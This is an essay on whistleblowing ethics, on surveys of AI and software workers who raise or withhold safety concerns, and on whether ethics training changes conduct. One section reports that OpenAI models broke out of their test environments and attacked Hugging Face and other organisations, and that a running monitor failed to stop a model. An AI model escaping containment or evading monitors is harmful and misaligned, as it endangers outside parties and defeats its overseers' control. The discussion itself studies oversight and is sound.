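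Most people would agree that no one is morally required to ruin herself, except perhaps in the most extreme emergencies. But this only excuses an employee from actions that would ruin her. She can usually ask a question, file a report or decline to sign a document without losing nearly that much. A researcher who earns $5 million a year and would lose half of it would make a large sacrifice, but hardly a ruinous one. A junior colleague who would lose her visa has a much stronger claim to be excused.

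People can also accept extra risk as part of a job. We expect more of a firefighter at a burning house than of a passer-by, and a company that hires someone to find safety problems presumably pays her to report unwelcome ones.

If people are excused from ruinous sacrifices, then the more harshly a company treats staff who disclose, the fewer of them have a duty to do so. This is awkward, because a company could excuse nearly everyone from reporting its worst behaviour by threatening lawsuits. The company would then be at fault for making disclosure so risky, even though the staff would not have done wrong by keeping quiet.

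### Two theories of when disclosure is a duty

Many business ethicists think that employees owe their firm some loyalty, so disclosing its secrets to outsiders needs a justification. Others reply that employment is just an exchange of labour for money and creates no such duty. The business ethicist Richard De George assumed that disclosure needs a justification and found one in preventing harm. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out his five conditions:

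1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat and her objection to her immediate superior, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. She has tried the company's other internal procedures, as far as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
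5. She has good reason to think that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

De George held that an employee may disclose if she meets the first three conditions, and must disclose if she meets all five. The internal steps give the company a chance to correct her if she is wrong. The fifth condition excuses her if protest would be hopeless or ruinous, and this may apply to many people. *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?* (2020), a review essay, discusses Kate Kenny's research on how hard it has been for people in international finance to blow the whistle and bring about change.

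In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1996) argued that this standard theory does not fit the facts about whistleblowers. The theory bases their duty on preventing harm at a reasonable personal sacrifice, but they often sacrifice a great deal. Some reveal wrongdoing, such as deception, that may not injure anybody. And they often fail to prevent the harm. Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer whose testimony to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster came too late to save the crew.

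Davis thought whistleblowers mainly have a duty to avoid complicity. On his theory, an employee must go public if she justifiably and correctly believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and that her own work for it will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals what she knows. She has this duty even if she does not expect disclosure to prevent anything. On this view, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have made him a party to a misleading account of the accident.

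Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, replied that Davis had misunderstood the standard theory and misread cases such as Challenger. For instance, one could say that Boisjoly's testimony might have helped to prevent another accident. Kline's main objection is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even when disclosure may ruin a company's reputation and put its employees out of work. The public presumably cares more about being protected from harm than about whether employees have clear consciences.

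Davis's theory also covers only people who still work for the organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory would exclude Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. Many people would find that odd. The theory would also exclude AI staff who speak out only after they resign.

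### An overstated safety result

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company tests a new model on 1,000 dangerous requests to see whether it refuses them. Her team leader discards 200 of them as badly worded, and the company's published safety report, which has her name on it, says that the model refused 98 percent. The model did refuse 784 of the 800 requests he kept, but it refused only 90 of the 200 he discarded, so the rate for all 1,000 is 87.4 percent. The evaluator thinks that most of the discarded requests were clear and that he dropped them to improve the result. She raises this with him, then with his manager, and then through the formal reporting channel, where she is told that the method was standard.

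De George's first condition concerns harm. The released model has a separate filter that blocks nearly all dangerous answers, so the inflated figure may not endanger anyone. If so, she fails that condition, and his theory does not even permit her to go public on these grounds. She may also fail the fourth condition, because an impartial observer who read the 200 requests might agree with the team leader. And if the filter already works, disclosure would correct the figure without preventing any injury.

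Davis would ask what she has contributed to. If the company is deliberately misleading the public about safety, that could be a serious wrong whether or not the filter works. Her data and name help make the claim believable, and will keep doing so if she says nothing. She would then have a duty to disclose, provided she is right about the deception. Resigning quietly would not help, because her work would remain in the report.

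The theories can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the filter is faulty, and an engineer on an unrelated product comes across the discarded results. He has good evidence, raising the problem internally has not worked, and disclosure would make the company repair the filter while doing him little harm. De George would require him to speak, but Davis would not, because his work does not contribute to the deception.

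| Version of the case | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator did the tests, and the filter works | Disclosure not permitted | Disclosure required |
| An unrelated engineer finds the results, and the filter is faulty | Disclosure required | Disclosure not required |
| The evaluator did the tests, the filter is faulty, and disclosure would get it repaired at a reasonable cost | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |

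The unrelated engineer is the harder case for Davis, because if people could be badly hurt and one report would prevent it, it seems irrelevant who did the tests. De George has more difficulty with the evaluator, who has a reason not to lend her name to a false claim even if nobody gets hurt. She may be able to act on that reason without disclosing anything, for example by insisting that the company take her name off the report, though Davis could answer that the evaluator's data would still support the claim.

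### Disclosure as part of the job

De George and Davis both picture an individual who breaks with her organisation. Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that whistleblowing as a break with the organisation can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They think it is a duty when it is part of how an organisation holds itself accountable. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that their view starts from the fact that the roles in an organisation depend on one another, so one person's misconduct threatens how the whole organisation works. Someone who reports misconduct is helping the organisation correct itself, and doing so is often part of her job.

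The evaluator's duty to report is more ordinary than the one De George or Davis describes. The company employs her to produce accurate results, so she should report an inflated one just as an accountant should report a false entry. Doing so requires no heroism, and her manager has no reason to treat it as disloyalty. The company must also provide a channel through which she can report problems and have them examined.

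Santoro objects to treating disclosure as a routine way to hold people accountable, and would keep it as a last resort. Jing objects that the theory relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well. The people running the channel replied to the evaluator without looking into the 200 discarded requests. She has done what her role requires, but the published figure is still 98 percent, and she must again decide as an individual whether to tell anyone outside the organisation.

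## Do AI staff stay silent, or speak and get overruled?

The evaluator who objected to the 98 percent figure tried every internal channel, but the figure stayed in the report. A company needs to know whether its staff mostly keep quiet, are overruled as she was, or lack the authority to act, so that it can choose between training, a check on its decisions and a wider right to stop work.

Researchers have mostly interviewed small groups of engineers and ethics specialists, few of whom work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of what outsiders know about staff at those companies comes from journalists and former employees.

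### A survey of 217 software workers

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring silence, overruling and lack of authority in the same group of people. The researchers surveyed 217 people with experience of the software industry, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Of these, 37 percent were software developers and 14 percent were data scientists. The researchers defined an ethical concern as any practice, decision or feature that could harm users or society, and asked the 123 people (57 percent) who thought their employer's software raised such concerns what they had done.

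| Situation | Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Rarely or never told senior colleagues their views | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Overruled | Telling them rarely or never influenced the product | 31 of 116 (27%) |
| No authority | Rarely or never able to intervene | 30 of 121 (25%) |

One person could appear in all three rows, so between 31 and 84 of the 123 had at least one of these problems.

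Silence is the least common of the three, although the differences are too small to rank them with confidence. About four in five people shared their views with senior colleagues more than rarely. If these answers are accurate, training quiet staff to speak up would reach fewer than a fifth of the people who saw a problem.

Respondents probably overstated how outspoken they had been. The Amsterdam students greatly overestimated how readily they would report a dangerous study, and people's memories of speaking up may be biased in the same direction. The concerns were also often modest. About a quarter of the written descriptions were about privacy, and the next most common subject was software that people with disabilities could not use. Asking for better colour contrast is a much smaller request than asking to postpone the launch of a model, so silence may be more common when the stakes are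 higher.

Olson and colleagues also found that people who gave their views more often had more influence on the product, with a correlation of 0.585. That is far stronger than the 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, but each person answered both questions in the same sitting, which tends to inflate a correlation. People may speak up again after they succeed and stop after they fail, or senior engineers may both speak more and carry more weight. If the first explanation is right, some of the 23 quiet people may have gone quiet after a manager overruled them.

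Women reported more frequent conversations with senior colleagues than men did, and Black respondents reported more influence than white respondents. These patterns may reflect differences between workplaces in the global North and South rather than sex or race, because more than half of the sample were either white men from the North or Black women from the South.

Release deadlines seem to make matters worse when employers put them first. Of the 22 people whose employers did so, 14 thought it interfered with how teams considered ethical issues. But 103 of the 180 people who answered the question thought their employers put quality standards first, which is surprising given the accounts engineers give in interviews.

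### Engineers who know and don't say

*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu and Collins, 2026), a Manchester study of "ethical awareness without ethical agency", reports much more about silence than about being overruled. It draws on interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. One participant considered all of the concerns valid, but thought that "none of them get raised". The study used grounded theory, which builds categories from what participants say instead of testing a prior hypothesis.

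The paper traces the gap to five mechanisms:

- **Fragmented responsibility.** Many engineers work on a layer of the software far from the people who will use it.
- **Compliance in place of ethics.** Companies hand ethical questions over to tools and checkboxes.
- **Misaligned incentives.** Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- **Financial pressure.** Commercial demands wear down people's ethical motivation over time.
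- **Missing skills.** Companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements for which they have no training.

An organisation could keep staff quiet without frightening them. An engineer who has filled in a checklist may sincerely believe she has raised the problem. Another might have objected in her first year but no longer care enough by her fifth, so it can be true that she stays silent because she doesn't care enough, even though her workplace made her that way.

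The fifth mechanism partly conflicts with the paper's conclusion that more ethics training will not fix the problem. If engineers lack the training to make the judgements their employers ask of them, more training should help with that, even if it doesn't change the other four mechanisms.

Vlasceanu and Collins found support for their central category among all participants, whatever their experience, employer or specialism. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because categories built from interviews usually fit those interviews. The University of Manchester announcement does not give the number of interviews, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings on more engineers.

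The interviews and the survey of 217 people may be more compatible than they seem. The survey counted people who spoke up, whereas the Manchester participant described concerns that nobody raised. The same engineer can report small problems to her manager every week and not mention the most serious one.

Practitioners in a third study, a doctoral dissertation, raised their concerns but gradually lost ground. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems about social bias. They often had to justify fairness to colleagues focused on deadlines, budgets and performance targets, and their intention to design responsibly weakened as projects went on. Several wanted outside standards, such as the European Union's AI Act, to support their case. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that successive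 deadlines can weaken a concern without anyone rejecting it.

### Staff whose job is to raise concerns

People whom companies employ to find ethical problems should be the least likely to stay silent, so their experience is a good guide to what happens after staff speak up. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

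Colleagues mostly welcomed the ethics workers, and many offered to help. But the ethics workers had no authority to require changes before a launch, and product managers controlled the time and money needed for changes. One interviewee recalled teams that did not object to her suggestions but told her they had to get to launch. Other teams acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it.

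Teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, when any serious change threatened the launch date. Those consulted during design described better experiences, because they could still influence the product. Requiring an early review of every project would help these workers more than a course in persuasion, which several of them were already good at.

They also had to meet a high standard of proof. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products alone than by slowing them down. He never saw evidence that concrete while he was there, so the company carried on as before. Thiokol's engineers had the same difficulty when NASA asked them for numbers the night before the Challenger launch. In both cases, the burden of proof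 fell on the people who wanted caution.

A director who did not work on ethics, called Siva in the paper, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch. He explained that the company was well managed and "issues like that rarely surface". Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A senior manager who hears of no problems can easily conclude that there are none, so a survey of executives would be a poor way to measure how often staff stay silent.

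The ethics workers who succeeded did so partly by hiding what they were doing. One of them, Kate, very rarely uses the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Instead, she offers to help them make a better product. This seems to work, but anyone counting ethical objections at her company would miss hers and the problems she got fixed.

Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left before he had to choose between staying silent and speaking up. He resigned because he realised that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would need to act as a whistleblower, with no protection. Such departures are easy to overlook because there may never have been a specific warning for the company to reject.

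Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 who took part refused to be recorded. People with the worst experiences may have been less free to talk than others, or more willing to, so it is hard to know which way this skews the findings.

Outside auditors have similar complaints. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the client did not carry out. Rejection is therefore a common experience, but the figure does not measure how often clients reject recommendations, since an auditor with a long career is likely to have had at least one rejected.

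Some objections are much harder to satisfy than others. A 2023 study by Widder and colleagues, as Olson and colleagues describe it, covered concerns about wider harms such as military uses, surveillance and manipulative advertising, and found that addressing them often depended on individual initiative. A manager can partly satisfy a complaint about testing by repeating some of the tests, but short of giving up the product, she can't do much for an engineer who thinks the company should not be selling surveillance software.

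Even a company that listens to its researchers cannot always give them the influence they want. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a conceptual paper, argues that AI research often reaches military and surveillance systems indirectly, through civilian work, and that researchers frequently have no institutional means of influencing how others use it. The right to stop a launch would not help a researcher worried about what a customer does two years later.

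### Two warnings at OpenAI

The closest real counterparts to the engineer with the missing monitoring records are two OpenAI employees. The *New York Times* reported their story in September 2026, and Business Standard ran an abridged version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two told top executives by email that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

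The executives answered the emails and gave a reason, so "overruled" describes what happened to the employees better than "ignored". The reason was reportedly about the schedule. If the executives had also argued that the existing monitoring was good enough, the exchange would look more like an honest disagreement about risk, the kind that defenders of holding back have in mind.

The evidence for the warning is strong because the reporters saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times (2026), which ran the story under the same headline, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

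Hindsight also makes the two employees look wiser than they may have seemed when they wrote. Executives at a large company presumably receive many warnings, and reporters go back to the ones that came before an accident. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack either, since in the later failure that David Robinson criticised, a monitor was running but did not stop the model. Still, OpenAI now monitors its most capable models in most settings, which suggests that the company could have done what the employees asked.

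Outsiders who warned OpenAI about other weaknesses described a similar reception. Business Standard reports that independent security researchers found bugs that let them see employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their warnings. These researchers had no OpenAI manager to please or promotion to lose. If their account is right, the problem was how the company handled bad news, and employees would have faced it even if they had been more willing to speak up.

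### What employees tell outsiders

By November 2026, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether their companies should release new models at all. Mills (2026) covered these debates in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with them. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

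This evidence suggests that AI staff do speak up. One of the people quoted, the head of Anthropic's research on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But a senior researcher who repeats a worry his chief executive has already published takes much less of a risk than a junior engineer who wants to delay a launch. Many junior staff may therefore stay silent even at a company where senior staff disagree openly.

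Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. This is a prediction, so it is weaker evidence of overruling than the OpenAI emails, which record a decision. Several employees at frontier companies thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Executives may hear the warnings and discount them, or managers may soften the warnings before passing them on, as the hypothetical engineer softened her own message twice before sending it. The first problem calls for a check on executives' decisions, and the second for a more direct way for staff to reach executives.

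Staff had shared similar worries with outsiders two years earlier. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes a 2024 report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department after speaking with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their company had too few measures to contain the kind of advanced system it expected to build soon.

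According to Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, many of these people had considered going public and thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they did. Staff who sign open letters did go public. The Gladstone interviews are evidence about public whistleblowing more than about silence at work, because someone who is silent in public may be arguing with her manager every week. The report withheld the names of the people and their companies, which protects them but makes it impossible to check whether anybody dealt with their concerns.

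### Launches that companies delayed

Companies sometimes hold back a model because of what their own staff find. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that, to improve security, the company had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

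Somebody had to run the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and report the results, and somebody senior had to act on them, so evidence from inside the company delayed the launch. This fits poorly with the idea that executives always put the schedule first. It doesn't show that an employee's objection caused the delay, because outsiders don't know whether the testers had to argue for it or everyone agreed once they saw the results.

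The contrast with the two emails suggests one reason why some warnings succeed. A company that orders a test has already agreed that the result matters, and it usually has a meeting where somebody must respond to it. When two worried employees send an email, nobody has asked for it, and answering it satisfactorily means reopening a plan. If this is right, the hypothetical engineer would do better if the company had decided beforehand that a launch cannot go ahead with a third of the monitoring records missing. She would then only have to report the figure, without persuading anyone that it was important.

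Timing may also explain the difference. The employees sent their emails before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it, when executives had much more reason to be careful. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the accident. Anthropic's delay is even harder to judge because the account comes from the company itself, which benefits from appearing cautious.

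### Concerns that nobody counts

The OpenAI emails show that some staff at a frontier company spoke clearly and were overruled. More courage would not have helped them. But outsiders are most likely to hear about cases like theirs.

A problem fixed quickly leaves hardly any trace. If the engineer tells the monitoring team on Monday and it repeats the runs by Wednesday, no one resigns and no reporter calls. Someone who never raised her concern has little to show a journalist and may be ashamed of having kept quiet. Someone whose manager overruled her has a grievance and perhaps a copy of the email, and she may feel freer to talk if she has left the company.

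An invented example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose staff at one company have 1,000 safety concerns in a year. They never raise 300 and raise the other 700, of which the company resolves 630 and rejects 70.

| What happened to the concern | Number | Chance that a reporter hears of it | Expected number reaching reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 630 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Never raised | 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 |
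| Overruled | 70 | 1 in 10 | 7 |

The company would overrule only 7 percent of concerns, but about two thirds of the cases that reach reporters would involve overruling. Staff silence would be more than four times as common as overruling, but reporters would hear about it less than half as often. A reader of the news would therefore recommend an appeals process, even though most of the unresolved concerns had never reached a manager.

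A different company could reject half the concerns its staff raised and still generate the same news stories. Outsiders can't tell the two companies apart, and their own leaders may not be able to either. Records of formal reports leave out staff who never filed one and problems that colleagues settled in conversation.

An anonymous survey could be more informative if it asked staff about the last safety problem they noticed, including whether they told anyone, what that person did, whether anybody involved had the authority to fix it, and whether they would raise such a problem again. The first three answers would distinguish silence from being overruled and from cases where nobody involved had the authority to act. The fourth would help identify people who spoke up without success and have decided not to do so again.

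## Does training change what people do?

If such a survey showed that most concerns never reached a manager, the company would probably offer training, which is cheap and doesn't require anybody senior to give up power. Whether that helps depends on what the training changes. For the engineer with the missing monitoring records, a course could improve her knowledge of why unmonitored runs are dangerous, her judgement about whether the launch should wait, her confidence that she could say so to the head of the launch, or her intention to do it. But none of these will get the tests repeated unless her conduct also changes and she speaks up that week.

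Researchers often give people a questionnaire at the end of a course instead of observing how they behave at work, because the questionnaire takes ten minutes and the observation can take years. The answers can be misleading. In the Amsterdam experiment, far more students predicted that they would report the dangerous study than actually reported it.

### What ethics courses improve

*A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 25 programmes and found that they had a minimal overall impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. But the results varied by outcome. According to SIOP, a professional body for workplace psychologists, the courses had a medium to large effect on moral reasoning, a small effect on awareness and no beneficial effect on behaviour. By the usual convention, a medium effect means that the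 average trained person scores higher than about 69 percent of untrained people, and a small effect means about 58 percent.

Only two of the studies measured behaviour, so they do not prove that courses cannot change it. But the courses improved moral reasoning most, and DeTienne and colleagues reported that moral reasoning only weakly predicts behaviour. This is a reason to doubt that teaching ethics will close the gap between recognising a problem and acting on it.

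Ethics courses seem to have improved since then, and focused workshops for professionals do particularly well. But many evaluations still use poor measures, such as students' written answers, which naturally improve after a term spent learning what the teacher considers a good answer.

Courses for scientists show a similar pattern. *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching*, a systematic review, sorts the claims in 44 sources by four stages of ethical decision-making that closely resemble the psychologist James Rest's.

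| Stage | Sources claiming that teaching improves it | Of those, sources with evidence | Sources claiming that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 36 | 31 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Motivation | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Action | 13 | 13 | 8 |

Sources that claim training improves awareness outnumber those that deny it by 18 to 1, but for action the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1. Researchers therefore disagree much more about action than about awareness. The count cannot show how much training helps, because it gives a small study as much weight as a large one.

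### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people in computing, intends its code of ethics to guide decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code does so. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. Everyone then said how they would act in 11 situations, most based on dilemmas that developers had posted online.

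The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43 percent) said they would build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38 percent).

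The experiment measured intention, which is usually easier to change than conduct, so a clear failure would count against codes of ethics. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, even a difference of 15 percentage points on one question could be due to chance. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general reminder. And a few minutes reading a code is very little training.

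A real example may work better than a list of principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards said they would build the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 said they would. McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so the students who recognised the story may already have cared more about ethics. At Volkswagen itself, engineers objected to management but did not go to the authorities, so a course on recognising the problem would have taught them nothing new.

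### An exam with fewer questions about ethics

The best evidence that training changes conduct comes from American finance. Many prospective investment advisers take an exam called the Series 66. Until 2010, 80 percent of its questions covered rules and ethics, including an adviser's duty to put clients' interests first, and the rest covered technical subjects such as market theory. In 2010, the share on rules and ethics fell to 50 percent.

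In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change to estimate the effect of the ethics questions. Suppose two advisers work in the same office of a firm in 2014. One passed the exam in 2009 and the other in 2010, so the first had to learn more about rules and ethics. They share an employer, a market and probably much the same bonus scheme, so none of these can easily explain a difference in their conduct.

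Advisers who had passed the older exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. The data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017. The recorded misconduct ranged from failing to tell customers about a risk to forging signatures and theft (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught*).

People who qualified before 2010 had also been advisers for longer, and the financial crisis may have changed who was attracted to the job or driven away from it. The researchers accounted for experience and concluded that the exam had changed advisers' views of acceptable conduct, and that neither knowledge of specific rules nor differences in who chose to qualify fully explained the effect. Because the exams were not assigned at random, some other difference between the two groups could still explain part of the result. But the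 study is strong evidence against the view that training achieves nothing unless employers also change what they reward.

The result may not carry over to the engineer. An adviser who decides not to forge a signature doesn't need anyone else to agree. The engineer has done nothing wrong herself, but she has to persuade other people to delay a launch they have worked towards for months. Training that makes people behave better might not make them more willing to challenge someone else.

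The study does include one response to other people's misconduct, which is leaving the firm. When the bank Wells Fargo admitted in 2016 that it had opened millions of fake accounts, the advisers who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave. Across the industry, firms that such advisers left in one year were also more likely to have a scandal emerge the next year, perhaps because the advisers had noticed early warning signs, such as aggressive sales or a failure to discipline offenders. The researchers did not measure whether the advisers had complained before leaving.

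That would be a mixed result for an AI company, because its training would have made people unwilling to tolerate wrongdoing and the company would then lose them. Hirschman pointed out that when the people who care most leave, those who remain have a weaker voice.

### Whether anyone is watching

Brian Mayhew and Pamela Murphy measured behaviour directly in a 2009 experiment with accounting students, who could earn more money by reporting false figures. One group had just completed an ethics programme and the other had not. The two groups lied at nearly the same rate when they were anonymous, but the trained students lied significantly less when their classmates would see what they had reported.

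The programme had apparently taught students what others would disapprove of, without making them much more honest in private. This is compatible with Sutherland's explanation of the exam result. He told MIT Sloan that ethics training can raise both the value people place on their reputation and the psychological cost of misconduct. An explanation based on reputation is discouraging in the engineer's case, because if she keeps quiet about the missing records, probably nobody will ever know that she saw them. Her silence is therefore closer to the anonymous condition.

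Teaching can also change what people do when they have little to lose. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues had some university students discuss the ethics of eating meat and others discuss charitable giving, then looked at what food they bought. Meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of purchases in the first group and did not change in the second. According to *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication*, a second randomised trial also found that such classes reduced meat-eating. These results are impressive for a short class, but changing what they ate did not put the students' careers at risk.

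The effects of workplace training can also last. In 2014 Danielle Warren and colleagues reported on employees of an American bank who attended a single ethics training session. Two years later, the employees reported seeing less unethical behaviour than before the session and having stronger intentions to behave ethically. The researchers only compared results from before and after the training, so other changes at the bank may have contributed. They also relied on what employees said.

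### Speaking up in hospitals

A junior doctor who sees a senior surgeon about to make a mistake is in much the same position as an engineer before a launch. She may be wrong, the surgeon controls her career, and everyone wants to get on with the operation. But she has an advantage over the engineer because she can usually see the danger in front of her.

*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 literature review, includes a handful of studies of training. In two of them, interns and residents (doctors in training) spoke up better afterwards. In three others, more participants felt able to speak up, which is a measure of confidence. One of those three also described, with little data, how people communicated better after team training by using one another's names and confirming that they had heard a message. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A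 systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, still found a shortage of research on how to make hospital teams feel safer about speaking up.

The best-known technique is the two-challenge rule, which hospitals borrowed from aviation. A doctor who sees a danger raises it, and raises it again if she gets no satisfactory answer. If that fails too, she takes stronger action, such as calling in another senior doctor. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues put trainee anaesthetists through a simulated operation, taught them the rule and then ran another simulation. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in the second simulation.

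They may have improved partly because they had already been through one simulation and knew what the teachers were looking for. Daniel Raemer and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2016 randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists. Before their simulated operation, some attended a workshop on speaking up and the rest did not. The workshop made no detectable difference to how often or how well they spoke up.

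The trial is stronger evidence than the before-and-after study, but the two studies also had different participants. Trainees may have more to learn, or fewer settled habits to overcome. A workshop of less than an hour may also be too short to change how an experienced doctor behaves towards a surgeon she has worked with for years.

Besides giving a junior doctor words to use, the two-challenge rule permits her to go over her superior's head after two attempts, and everyone in the room knows this. The engineer who got the reply "noted, thanks" could use a similar rule, provided the company had told the head of the launch to expect a second message and named someone to receive a third.

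### Rehearsing what to say

Mary Gentile, a business ethics educator, designed a course called Giving Voice to Values for people who already know what they think is right. She developed it with the Aspen Institute and the Yale School of Management, and published a book about it in 2010. Given a case in which an engineer thinks a launch should not go ahead, her students would assume the engineer is right and work out how to get it delayed, rather than debate the decision as they would in a conventional ethics class.

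The students consider what each person stands to gain or lose, and what objections the engineer will hear. Gentile thinks these objections are predictable. People say that everyone does it, that it makes no real difference, that it isn't their responsibility, or that they want to be loyal to their colleagues. The students then write a script, try it out on one another and revise it.

The engineer might end up writing, "A third of our runs have no monitoring record, and repeating them would take two days. Can we launch on Monday instead, or should the safety report mention the gap?" This is much harder to answer with "noted, thanks" than a message saying she has some concerns. It gives the head of the launch two acceptable choices, and leaving the gap out of the report would be awkward once the engineer has asked about it in writing.

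Research on people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis helped inspire the method. Some rescuers remembered discussing with an older person, years earlier, what they would do in a moral conflict. Those conversations may have helped, but many people who rescued nobody may have had similar ones, and interviews with rescuers alone cannot show how many.

Tests of the method have mostly measured confidence. When Anne Christensen, Jane Cote and Claire Latham reported in 2018 on its use with accounting students, the main outcome was the students' confidence in handling ethical conflicts. Confidence probably matters to someone who softens her message twice before sending it. But there is little evidence that people who take the course later raise more concerns at work, or that their managers act on those concerns.

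Gentile's approach could still do more than the training in the earlier worked example, which only made the engineer care more about the tests. A good script could raise her chance of changing the decision. But with the original figures, that chance would have to rise from 5 percent to more than 52.5 percent before speaking up was worthwhile for her. If the script was also tactful enough to halve the risk of retaliation, the threshold would fall to 27.5 percent. A skilled speaker might reach that with an undecided manager, but not with one who has already promised the board a launch date.

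### Teaching people early

Supporters of training can reasonably reply that most courses teach the wrong thing to the wrong people. They would teach staff what to do, and train them before they pick up bad habits. Evidence from the securities exam supports early training. Cutting the ethics questions affected the least experienced advisers most and had little or no effect on those with a record of misconduct. Sutherland calls this "priming", meaning that early exposure to rules and ethics prepares people to behave well later. Similarly, the trainee anaesthetists improved but the experienced ones did not.

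The evidence for teaching people what to do is weaker. According to SIOP's summary of Waples and colleagues' analysis, job-specific content worked better than general ethics content, which fits this approach. But courses on reasoning did better than courses that trained ethical behaviours. This may only reflect the tests, because a course on reasoning should improve scores on a test of reasoning. Only two studies measured behaviour, so the analysis could not show which kind of course changes what people do.

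Early training also reaches people when they have the least power. A new engineer may finish her first month ready to challenge a launch, but she has to do it as the most junior person in the company. If her manager ignores her twice, she may conclude that the course doesn't reflect how her company works. An adviser who learned not to forge signatures can keep practising what he learned, even in a junior role.

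### Whether training engineers harder would help

Vlasceanu predicts that training individual engineers harder will not solve the problem. The Manchester researchers asked engineers what stood in their way, but did not test whether training changed their conduct. The securities exam provides good evidence against the strongest version of Vlasceanu's claim, since advisers with more ethics training behaved better than others in the same workplaces.

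Training has changed conduct most clearly where people could act alone, such as by refusing to make a dishonest sale or eat meat. There is much less evidence that it helps people challenge a superior, and the best trial found no benefit. Training also cannot give an engineer the authority to postpone a launch, although it can teach her to use authority she already has. More lessons on ethical principles seem particularly unlikely to help engineers who can already name the safeguards they want.

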